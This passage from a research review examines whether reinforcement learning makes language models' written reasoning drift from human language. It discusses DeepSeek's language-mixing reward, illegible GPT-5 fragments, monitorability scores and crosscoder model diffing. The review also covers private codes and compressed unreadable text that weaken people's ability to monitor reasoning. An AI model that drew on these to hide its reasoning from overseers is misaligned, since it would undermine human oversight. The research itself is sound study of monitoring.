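$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{\mathrm{HL}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers in human language. Nobody can compute $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$, so they treat it as a fixed unknown. The average runs over what people would write, so the score is high when the model has almost stopped writing such things, and it barely registers additions. A model that wrote exactly as people do half the time and in a private code the other half would score only $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

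They prove three theorems, which assume among other things that every text has at least a tiny probability under $P^{\mathrm{HL}}$ and under the model.

**RLVR permits unlimited drift.** A training run here means any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. For each problem, the proof pairs the correct answer with the reasoning text that people would be least likely to write, then gives that pair more and more of the total probability. The expected reward never falls, while the probability of all other reasoning shrinks towards zero, so the drift score grows without limit. This is a worst-case result, since the proof constructs the sequence by hand and doesn't show that any training algorithm would produce it.

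Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) puts a finite limit on how far a model can drift. An SFT run here means any sequence of models that never gets worse at predicting the example data. The examples include the reasoning, so a model that abandoned that reasoning would predict them less well. The limit depends on the examples and can be high if they are far from human writing. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular SFT run may drift further than a run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on the same task.

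For any limit on the drift score, some looser limit allows a strictly higher expected reward. The model with the highest possible reward gives only the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, so this model has an infinite drift score. Mixing a little of it into the best model under a given limit raises the reward. The mixture must therefore exceed that limit, because no model within the limit has a higher reward than the best one.

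That last theorem sounds like a proof that capable models must stop reasoning in human terms. It is much weaker than that, because the drift score covers answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time, whatever they write beforehand. A model copies their reasoning exactly but answers correctly 99% of the time. Its score is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.99}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.01}\approx0.14.$$

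At 99.9999% accuracy the score is about 1.06, and each further tenfold cut in errors adds 0.23. At perfect accuracy the score is infinite, even though the reasoning is word for word the same. The theorem also doesn't determine how much a cap on the score reduces reward. In this example, a cap of 1.06 loses one correct answer in a million.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this still counts as language drift. They say that if a model kept human reasoning but gave right answers to a problem people usually get wrong, it would be writing bad arguments followed by good conclusions, so the words in those arguments must have changed their meaning. But the model could instead write the correct argument more often than people do, using words with their usual meanings. The score would still count this as drift because the model has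 stopped making common mistakes, and it would be infinite for a textbook author who never made an error.

So evidence that readable reasoning lowers performance has to come from experiments. Sullivan and Koller cite one case, in which DeepSeek penalised a model for mixing languages. The model's reasoning became easier to read, but its results got somewhat worse. Sullivan and Koller's own experiments did not test the theorem about caps.

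### RL's Razor

The theorems concern which outcomes training allows, while *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) studied which ones it tends to reach. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. Some runs used SFT, and others used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on unrelated skills. As the GRPO-trained models improved at the new task, their older skills barely changed. The SFT-trained models reached similar scores on the new task only by losing much more of their older skills.

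A toy experiment comes close to the question of concepts. A small network learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained further on the digits, with any even number now counting as a correct label for an even digit. It could have labelled every 4 as an 8 without losing any reward. SFT on an arbitrary set of correct labels quickly made the network worse at recognising clothing, while reinforcement learning, which rewarded any correct label, did much less damage. A simple curve based on the network's KL divergence from its starting point, measured on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting here, and 71% in the language models.

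Shenfeld and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Discarding a model's wrong outputs and keeping the rest in the same proportions gives the fully correct distribution closest to the original in KL divergence. They prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward, repeated policy-gradient updates end at the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. For the private code, that policy has a share of about 1.1%, not 60%. The proof assumes that the set of policies the model can represent is convex, which may not be true of real networks.

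Other tests showed that the protection does not come from rewards as such. An algorithm that trained on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO. In the digit task, a network trained with SFT on the correct labels closest to its original ones forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. So the result applies when good solutions exist near the starting point. If even the nearest one is far away, the model must still move far to reach it. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test frontier models.

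### Sharpening

If reinforcement learning stays close to the base model, it may mostly make existing behaviour more frequent, which is called sharpening. Yue and colleagues tested for this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem it solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. A high $k$ therefore shows whether a model can do a task at all, while $k=1$ shows how reliably it does it.

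Models trained with RLVR solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems that included images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, the success rate on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning.

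The base model was also already quite likely to write the reasoning that the trained models produced, although this check used only two problems. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 did not preserve breadth. The penalised model did about as well as the unpenalised one when given one attempt, but much worse when given 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR made the base model's good reasoning easier to draw out but added no new reasoning. Distillation from a stronger model, however, extended the range of problems the student could solve.

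*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the narrowing. On-policy training mostly reinforces solutions that are already likely, and learning to solve some problems made the model less likely to produce correct solutions to others. In the paper's runs, pass@256 fell below the base model's level after about 300 steps.

Sharpening is reassuring about new concepts, because the trained model reasons in ways that a model of human text already could. It is less reassuring about disuse. If the model stops taking a correct approach, people who rely on the model lose access to that approach, even if the model still represents the underlying concepts.

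### The case for new behaviour

In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues replied that earlier runs had been too short and the tasks too familiar. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) recounts that long training extended what a model could solve on tasks it had initially done badly on, such as puzzles made of letters arranged on a grid.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on *ProRL*, later tested its models with thousands of attempts per question. Out of about 3,400 questions, the second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve. Much of the improvement was in reliability. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first version was right on 96% of single attempts, against 12% for the starting model, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every puzzle. On a few other kinds of task, it stayed ahead even at the largest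 number of attempts. The starting model had already learned from another model's reasoning, so this comparison does not show how far *ProRL*'s models moved from a base model.

Sun and colleagues built a cleaner test, using puzzles in which a program sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented the programming language and the puzzles, so no model could have seen them. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO also failed because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, before switching to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 steps the model solved under 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose suddenly, and it eventually solved all of them.

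This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can add behaviour, at least when people design the intermediate rewards. But in a separate test on simulations of bouncing balls, trained models mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution, though they could handle harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of familiar skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine skills in new ways if the model already had the individual skills.

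### The dispute in 2026

Newer work suggests that both sides measured real effects. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that one success in eight attempts implies near-certain success in 256. Further training on that problem therefore cannot raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the model's range of solutions. In their main experiment, training from the fifth pass through the data to the twentieth raised single-attempt success on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A falling total can conceal new abilities, because the model did learn to solve some problems that the base model never had, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks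 rose above the base model's level.

The checkpoint from which reinforcement learning starts may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint improved both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper's proposed explanation is that sharpening appears when SFT has already shown the model solutions to the same questions. But Yue and colleagues also started their mathematics runs from pretrained models, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Also, 32 attempts may be too few to show the crossover they found.

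*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) places most of the danger in problems that a base model rarely solves. Sharpening is safest where correct answers are already common, but it can eliminate rare correct answers. According to *The Unlearnability Phenomenon*, some problems remain unlearned even when the model occasionally earns a reward on them.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both the losses that Yue and colleagues found and the gains in *ProRL*. On a mixture of problems, RLVR mainly improved the model's performance on the easy ones and kept it near its starting point. Hard problems did the most to extend what the model could solve, but long training on them made it forget how to solve easier ones. In a familiar field such as mathematics, this forgetting can outweigh the gains and make training look like pure sharpening.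 In an unfamiliar field, the model has less to forget, so the gains are visible. However, the cleanest evidence for this explanation comes from small image classifiers.

The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning usually sharpens what the base model can already do on familiar tasks, and can produce new behaviour on unfamiliar ones if training is long or the rewards are well designed. Most of these experiments used models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Sullivan and Koller credit scaled-up reinforcement learning with most of the recent gains in reasoning, including solutions to long-standing mathematical problems. None of the comparisons with base models was done at that scale.

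A model can also behave in new ways without using new concepts. The robot-sorting programs used colours, sequences and branching rules, all of which people understand. Conversely, a model's concepts could change while it continued to solve the same problems. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), one of the few studies to examine a model's internals, found that RLVR changed the model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

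Sullivan and Koller propose a link between the two disputes. On a familiar task, the nearest good solution is one the base model already produces, so the model's language should change little. Training on a new task has to find unfamiliar behaviour, so the model's language may become unfamiliar too. Their small experiments fit this pattern. If they are right, the reassuring results about sharpening will be least useful for new tasks, which are the ones developers most want to train on next.

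Some researchers see closeness to the base model as a defect. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argue that learning from human text, followed by a KL penalty, keeps later reinforcement learning near the solutions people already use. They compared training a program to play Go on a small board by reward from the start with training it to imitate strong human players first, and took the results as support for their view. Go has clear rules and an exact winner, so the comparison is weak evidence about how such training would work in language. For language, they propose teaching a model to reason through rewards on artificial tasks with a small vocabulary, and only afterwards extending that reasoning to natural language. A model trained this way would not start from human concepts, so the results on closeness to a base model would give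 no reason to expect it to end up near them.

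## Drift in written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is the easiest place to look for drift, because anyone can compare it with ordinary prose. But it is an unreliable guide to the model's concepts, because a model can change its words without changing its ideas, or start using the same words to refer to different things. Two experiments with small networks, done years before the current reasoning models, show one case of each.

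### Codes that grew out of reward

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) put simulated agents in a flat world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to the red landmark, and could broadcast any of 20 symbols that had no meaning at first. The agents shared one reward and never saw human language. By the end of training, they communicated using separate symbols for the landmark colours, for actions such as going and looking, and for each other. The symbol for "go to" usually came first, so that the listener could start moving before it received the destination. In worlds with only one landmark, the agents formed no symbol for it.

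An outsider would understand nothing of this code, but every symbol stood for something that people have a word for, so it resembles an extreme case of rewording. The code is weak evidence that reward leads to human concepts in general, because the world contained little to talk about except colours, places and agents. The researchers also rewarded the agents for reusing popular symbols and for predicting one another's goals, which favoured a code with one symbol per meaning.

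*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) tested speaker networks with and without initial training on English. The speaker had to send a message that let a listener pick the right one of two pictures. On the harder pairs, a speaker trained on reward alone succeeded 98% of the time with the listener it had trained alongside, but people who read its messages did no better than chance.

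Another speaker learned to write English captions before it was trained on the reward. Its messages degraded into strings like "it is camping camping", and people using them chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 78% for the original captions. Adding a KL penalty for moving away from the captioning model brought back recognisable sentences and raised people's accuracy to 69%.

The researchers got better results by freezing the caption writer and using the reward only to choose among 20 of its captions. The chosen captions stayed fluent, and people did slightly better with them than with the original captions. But some words shifted in ways that a grammar check would not catch. One caption placed a tent "in the tree" when the tent was on the ground. The trained listener scored 92% with these captions while people scored 81%, which suggests that some captions had meanings for the two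 networks that they did not have for people.

A chain of thought needs even less agreement, because the same network writes and reads it. But a large language model starts from trillions of words of text, whereas this speaker's vocabulary was under 3,000 words.

### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case in a large model comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on two reasoning models. To train one of them, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, requiring a certain layout but giving no examples of how to reason. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The reasoning also became hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to the base model's training on several languages, mainly English and Chinese.

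For the successor, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then added a language-consistency reward to the reward for correct answers:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}.$$

For an English question, a 200-word response with 180 English words would score 0.9. The KL penalty could not have reliably kept the reasoning in the question's language, because DeepSeek set its weight at 0.001 and reset the reference model every 400 steps.

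DeepSeek tested the language reward separately on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from similar examples. Language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and coding scores slightly lower. That slight drop is the only measured loss behind the common claim that readable reasoning hurts performance, and it comes from a model about a hundredth the size of R1. Results for the full models were mixed. R1 scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on the 2024 competition (79.8% to 77.9%) and much higher on a coding benchmark, but lower on graduate-level science questions and a Chinese mathematics olympiad. The two models' training differed in too many ways to attribute any of these results to the language reward.

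The formula also doesn't measure whether words keep their usual meanings. It counts only which language each word belongs to, so a private code made entirely of English words would get the highest possible score. A consistency reward can stop a model from switching into Chinese, but the model could still come to use "tree" to mean "ground".

Language mixing is a doubtful example of drift. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also switch languages mid-sentence. If a model writes the Chinese word for "triangle" in an English proof, it has only changed the wording, and readers who know both languages can follow the proof as before.

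### The cost of keeping to one language

Later studies mostly look at a related problem, in which a model gets a question in one language and reasons in another. Several found that correcting this lowers accuracy. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), strict prompts and a reward for language consistency both lowered accuracy. One model trained on German questions kept to the required language up to 99.9% of the time but performed worse than when it could mix languages. *LANG* (2026) reports that one prompting method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's consistency from 23.3% to 85.1%, with an 11.3% drop in accuracy. *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) describes earlier work in which forcing the language through prompts made reasoning more readable but less accurate.

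These losses probably reflect a lack of practice more than any advantage of free expression, since the prompt makes the model reason in a language it has seldom reasoned in. If so, training in that language should reduce the losses, and some papers report that it does. *LANG* gave a model hints in the target language during training and improved its reasoning without reducing consistency. *Think Natively* (2025) penalised any response whose reasoning or answer left the language of the question, and rewarded agreement with the model's own stronger reasoning in English.

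The most careful test so far of whether language consistency reduces accuracy is in Greek. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) found that two of their starting models never reasoned mainly in Greek in 5,156 attempts at Greek questions. After supervised fine-tuning, the models did so on about 98% of questions. They then ran RLVR on a fine-tuned Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, fixing their predictions and pass marks in advance. They saw a clear risk that the model would stop reasoning in Greek. They report that in *Think Natively*, a reward for accuracy alone reduced a small model's language consistency to zero, though a consistency reward repaired it without hurting accuracy.

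In the Greek experiment there was nothing to repair.

| Training | Reasoning in Greek | Accuracy | Answers missing the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 97.98% | 73.7% | 24.1% |
| Random rewards | 98.06% | 74.0% | 22.1% |
| Rewards for correct, complete and properly formatted answers | 98.22% | 77.2% | 2.5% |
| The same, plus a language reward | 98.02% | 77.2% | 5.6% |

The language reward did not measurably reduce accuracy, and the model kept reasoning in Greek without it. But each row comes from a single run, and changing only the random seed had shifted accuracy by 7.7 points in an earlier set of fine-tuning runs, so a drop of two or three points could easily be hidden here. The RLVR was also light, with 2,000 prompts, a low learning rate and updates to small add-on matrices rather than the whole network. Longer, heavier training might have reduced the model's use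 of Greek.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also nearly published a performance loss that wasn't real. In an early comparison, the fine-tuned model scored 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on English ones, but the Greek questions were harder. When the researchers held the questions and the answer language fixed and varied only the language of the reasoning, the gap shrank to 1.4 points, well within the noise.

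"Reasoning in Greek" here means that at least 90% of the letters were Greek. People read only about 150 of the traces, to label the language of each sentence. The study therefore shows that reinforcement learning can leave the choice of language unchanged, but it gives much less evidence about whether the Greek words kept their meanings.

### Illegible passages in frontier models

Some reasoning from frontier models is much stranger than a switch of language. Sullivan and Koller reprint an excerpt that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, obtained from OpenAI's GPT-5. It contains fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", surrounded by stray quotation marks, and then "Now final code steps" in plain English. Reasoning like this makes it harder for people to monitor models for unsafe plans.

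Nobody can estimate how common the problem is from such excerpts, because people publish them for their strangeness. Jose (2025) studied it more systematically in *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, frontier reasoning models sometimes wrote apparently nonsensical passages inside otherwise valid reasoning, and removing those passages considerably reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the text was still useful to the model, and therefore legible to it.

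If the model were using these passages as a private language, cutting them out would lower its accuracy, but two other explanations would produce the same drop. A network does some computation for every token it writes, whatever the token is, so even meaningless text may help by allowing more computation. Cutting passages out also leaves the model with a broken text of a kind it has rarely had to continue.

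Evidence on 2026 models is thin because companies hide the raw reasoning. Sullivan and Koller note that Panfilov and colleagues (2026) also found that the internal reasoning of frontier models contained text that people can't read. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) describes something milder in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the reasoning that researchers could get it to show, the model wrote out only the crucial steps and did elementary ones without writing them down.

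A mild form of this drift is common in ordinary use. Users of Anthropic's Claude models call the models' clipped style "Claudish", and some have built translators for it. One example, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", is ugly but easy to translate into plain English as "Only owners can merge".

### An experiment with three small models

None of these cases isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because frontier models go through many kinds of training. Sullivan and Koller tried to isolate it by training three base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Some runs used SFT on the solutions, and others used RLVR, with a reward only for the right final answer. After searching for good settings, they ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs.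 They deliberately chose weak models so that an easy dataset could stand in for a hard new task.

To test their hypothesis that new behaviour brings language drift, they needed to know which models could improve by sharpening alone. It helped that a base model, after answering a question, goes on to invent another and answer that too. The scoring program counted only the last answer in the response, so a model whose first answer was often right could raise its score just by learning to stop.

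Qwen fit that description. Its last answer was right 20% of the time, and in another 41% of cases it first answered correctly but then kept writing. About two-thirds of its later gain came from stopping once it had answered. These two figures added up to only 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma, so those models had almost nothing to sharpen.

To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut each piece of reasoning at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three small instruction-trained models read each fragment and guessed the final answer without seeing the question, so they could not solve it themselves. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. The researchers then subtracted the SFT score from the RLVR score at each point and took the area under the resulting curve. A negative area means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow.

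| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility to the three readers, RLVR minus SFT | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| The same, with versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs of the same model, RLVR minus SFT | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| The same, with versions of similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

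Only the signs of the areas matter here, and they match the hypothesis. RLVR made reasoning harder to follow than SFT did in the two models that had to learn something new, and made no real difference in the one that mostly sharpened what it could already do. The areas are not percentages, so −0.24 does not mean that readers were right 24 points less often.

For the last two rows, the readers were the other four runs of the same model, trained by the same method. The Llama runs were less legible to one another after RLVR than after SFT, and so were the Gemma runs. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction, so that even a model trained on the same problems might be unable to follow another's reasoning. The difference may be partly due to the SFT runs all imitating the same set of solutions, which would make their writing similar.

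The researchers also checked that the models used what they wrote. The probability of the final answer generally rose as the models were given more of the reasoning. When the researchers swapped in reasoning of similar length from a different problem, that probability fell sharply, by 0.69 on average in one of the Llama RLVR runs. The content of the reasoning therefore contributed to these models' answers, and extra computation can't explain the results.

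The experiment used only one dataset and models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the reasoning never became nearly as strange as the GPT-5 excerpt. The readers were small models rather than people. The conclusion about sharpening depends on a single model, the largest of the three and by far the best at the task. The experiment also compared RLVR with SFT rather than with the base model, so some of the gap may come from SFT making the reasoning more regular rather than RLVR making it less regular.

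Legibility is also a rough proxy for drift. Much of the RLVR reasoning from Llama is readable but padded. When asked how many DVDs a shop sold, one model restated how many customers came in and how many bought one each before multiplying. Padding pushes the calculation towards the end, so a reader who sees only the first half has less to go on, even though every sentence makes sense.

Other examples look more like a change of meaning. One problem was to find the cost of grooming a dog when the groomer charges $100 and gives a 30% discount. The RLVR model called the $100 "the total cost of the dog", subtracted $30 and got the right answer. In another problem, Lily made 50 friends and Amy made 20 more than Lily. A Gemma model wrote that Lily's total was 50 + 50 = 100, added 20, and correctly reported that the two had 120 friends together. Here "Lily's total" refers to an intermediate sum rather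 than to Lily's 50 friends.

Sullivan and Koller read the dog example as a shift in what the words refer to. It could also be an ordinary error, since these models got most problems wrong. Even a Gemma model fine-tuned on human-written solutions wrote that 10 − 15 = 5.

### When RLVR makes reasoning more informative

Reinforcement learning can also have the opposite effect, at least for a while. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) gave 800 steps of GRPO training to two models (1.5 and 4 billion parameters) that had already learned to write long reasoning. In most tests, they added a hint to a question and asked a larger model to judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the judge flagged by the share of uninfluenced answers that it did not flag, so a judge that flagged every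 answer would score zero.

Averaged over both models and several kinds of test, the score rose within the first 300 steps whatever the training data, by amounts ranging from 0.06 with science questions to 0.17 with instructions that had checkable requirements. Progress slowed over the next 500 steps. Compared with its early peak, the score rose by another 0.03 to 0.09 in four of the six training settings, did not change with science training, and fell by 0.04 with mathematics training. The early gains are somewhat inflated because they use the best score from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high.

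Some failures also do not show up in the averages. Science training made the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning slightly less informative on science questions and much less informative on code. Performance and informativeness did not consistently improve together, and some models became more capable while their reasoning became less informative.

This fits the small-model experiment better than it first appears to. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of the gain to sharpening, in which the models settled on a narrower range of responses, and to greater attention to the prompt. Their models already reasoned in a readable style, so sharpening would make that style more consistent. Training on very hard problems brought almost no gain. Sullivan and Koller's account predicts something similar, since sharpening can't help models solve such problems.

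However, the two studies measured different things. A reader may be able to predict a model's answer from its chain of thought even if the chain never mentions the hint that led to the answer. A model can also write more informative reasoning without relying on it more, and Xiong and colleagues found no sign that the gains came from greater reliance.

### What a translation test would settle

Most of the drift described here is compatible with unchanged concepts. Code-switching and Claudish change only the wording, and padding adds text without rewording anything. Zhu and colleagues (2026), whose work Sullivan and Koller describe, show most clearly that unreadable text can carry ordinary content. They prompted language models to compress text into a form that people could not read, but that other models could still use with little loss. The experiment involved no training, so the models'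 concepts could not have changed.

The GPT-5 fragments are harder to classify. They could be compressed English, filler that gives the network room to compute, or expressions of something that English has no words for. A translation test could help to tell these apart. One model, which does not see the question, translates the strange passages into plain English. The original model then finishes the problem with the translation in place of its own text. For comparison, it also finishes the problem with unrelated text of the same length in that place. If $A$ is accuracy in each condition, the share of the passages' value that survives translation is

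$$R=\frac{A_{\text{translated}}-A_{\text{unrelated}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{unrelated}}}.$$

Suppose accuracy is 80% with the original passages, 60% with unrelated text and 78% with the translation. Then $R$ is 0.9, so nearly everything the passages contributed can be put into English, which would be strong evidence of rewording. If accuracy with unrelated text were as high as with the original, the denominator of $R$ would be close to zero, and the passages would look like filler. The translator must not see the question, because a capable one could solve the problem itself and include the solution in the translation.

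A low $R$ would be harder to interpret. The passages might express a new concept, which would be addition, but the translator might also be poor, or the model might have become worse at using plain English than its own shorthand. Paraphrasing the readable parts of the same reasoning would help estimate how much any rewriting reduces accuracy. Even then, a failed translation would not rule out that another translator could succeed.

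A better test for shifted words is a new problem in which the shift matters. The model that wrote "the cost of the dog" could get a question that states one price for the dog and another for its grooming. If it keeps the two apart, it only picked a bad label. If it regularly confuses them, and the base model did not, the distinction has weakened, which would be a step towards disuse or loss.

Translating an agent's written reasoning does not by itself show whether that reasoning affected its decision. If the sales agent from the billing example writes "cust ok, bill sent", we could translate the note perfectly and still not know whether the customer's agreement affected the decision to bill.

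## Changes in the model's internal features

If training has changed a model's words but not its concepts, the features inside the network should be much the same before and after. Researchers check this through model diffing, which compares the internal activity of two versions of a model on the same text. This method avoids many of the problems of judging concepts from written reasoning, but it depends heavily on the tool that finds the features.

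### How a crosscoder compares two models

The usual tool for comparing two models' internal features is the crosscoder. It converts both models' activity on a piece of text into a short list of active features, then approximately reconstructs each model's activity from that list.

Let $O$ be the original base model and $T$ the trained one, and let $a^{(O)}(x)$ and $a^{(T)}(x)$ be their activity at some layer when they read the token $x$. A shared encoder combines the two:

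$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{(O)}a^{(O)}(x)+W^{(T)}a^{(T)}(x)+b\big).$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so each feature is either off or on to some degree. Both models share the resulting list $f$, but each has its own decoder:

$$\hat a^{(i)}(x)=\sum_k f_k(x)\,d_k^{(i)}+b^{(i)},\qquad i=O,T.$$

The vector $d_k^{(i)}$ is what feature $k$ contributes to the activity of model $i$ when it is on. Training adjusts the encoder and both decoders to minimise

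$$\mathcal L=\sum_{i}\big\lVert a^{(i)}-\hat a^{(i)}\big\rVert^2+\beta\sum_k f_k\big(\lVert d_k^{(O)}\rVert+\lVert d_k^{(T)}\rVert\big).$$

The first term measures the crosscoder's error in reconstructing the activity. The second is a sparsity penalty, which rises with each active feature in proportion to the size of its vectors. It trains the crosscoder to describe each token with only a few features, which tend to be easier for people to interpret.

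Researchers then compare the sizes of each feature's two vectors:

$$r_k=\frac{\lVert d_k^{(T)}\rVert}{\lVert d_k^{(O)}\rVert+\lVert d_k^{(T)}\rVert}.$$

A feature with $r_k$ near 0.5 is shared by both models. If $r_k$ is near 1, the feature appears only in the trained model, which suggests that training added it. If $r_k$ is near 0, the feature appears only in the base model, which suggests that training removed it. For example, a feature whose vector has size 3 in the trained model and size 1 in the base model has an $r_k$ of 0.75. The ratio ignores direction, so a feature that the two models store in quite different directions can still score 0.5.

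### Supervised and reinforcement learning on the same problems

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare SFT with reinforcement learning. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with each method on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers and no KL penalty. In the SFT runs, the models imitated full worked solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers trained the crosscoders on activations from the models' middle layers, using 400 million tokens, half from DeepSeek-R1 reasoning and half from general text.

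Most features were shared in every comparison, and the number of features fell roughly exponentially towards either end of the scale. SFT produced many features with ratios above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and left a noticeable number found only in the base model. Reinforcement learning produced few features at either end. A crosscoder trained on all three versions at once showed the same pattern, as did runs that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although that model had already been through post-training.

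The models' test scores fit this pattern. SFT and reinforcement learning both greatly improved Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics. But on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model's score fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, and only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* also found that models forget less after reinforcement learning than after SFT.

The type of training may not fully explain the differences, though Shi and colleagues attribute them solely to it. The problems were identical, but the SFT models also learned from another model's reasoning, and their learning rate was 50 times as high as in reinforcement learning. Some of the new features may reflect the other model's style or the higher learning rate. This doesn't affect the finding that reinforcement learning left most features in place.

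Shi and colleagues also compared five checkpoints from each run, listing the 50 features most specific to the trained model at each one. Many of the SFT features stayed on the list from early in training, but almost none of the reinforcement learning features lasted from one checkpoint to the next until near the end. The researchers interpret this turnover as a gradual search for useful features. It could also be noise, because if hardly any features are specific to the trained model, the top 50 barely differ from the rest and small fluctuations are enough to reshuffle them.

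### Intervening on the features

To find out which features mattered, Shi and colleagues took questions that the base model got wrong and the reinforcement-trained model got right. They measured how much more active each feature was in the trained model, then kept those that stood out on all five general question sets. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger.

Setting these features to zero in the trained models made them fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the model and question set. Fixing the same features at a high value in the base models made them answer 12.5% to 56% of the questions correctly. The effects also appeared on two question sets that had not been used to choose the features. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not naturally use it.

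The way Shi and colleagues chose the questions makes these gains look more impressive than they are. The base models had failed on every question, so their scores could only rise. On OpenBookQA, which offers four options, a model that dropped its wrong answer and picked another at random would be right a third of the time, and the smaller model's gain was 36%. PIQA, one of the additional sets, has only two options, so any change of answer is a correction. The trained models' scores could only fall, because any change of answer counts as damage. Shi and colleagues report no control in which they altered random features instead. The 56% gain, on a science test with four options, is well above what random switching would produce, so at least part of the effect is probably real.

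The researchers also selected the features by their effect rather than their meaning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a person would recognise any of them as a concept.

### Reusing directions from the base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how backtracking arises in reasoning models, which often stop, write something like "wait" and try another approach. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. They ran the original base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the reasoning model's transcripts, averaged the base model's internal states from shortly before each backtrack, and subtracted its overall average state.

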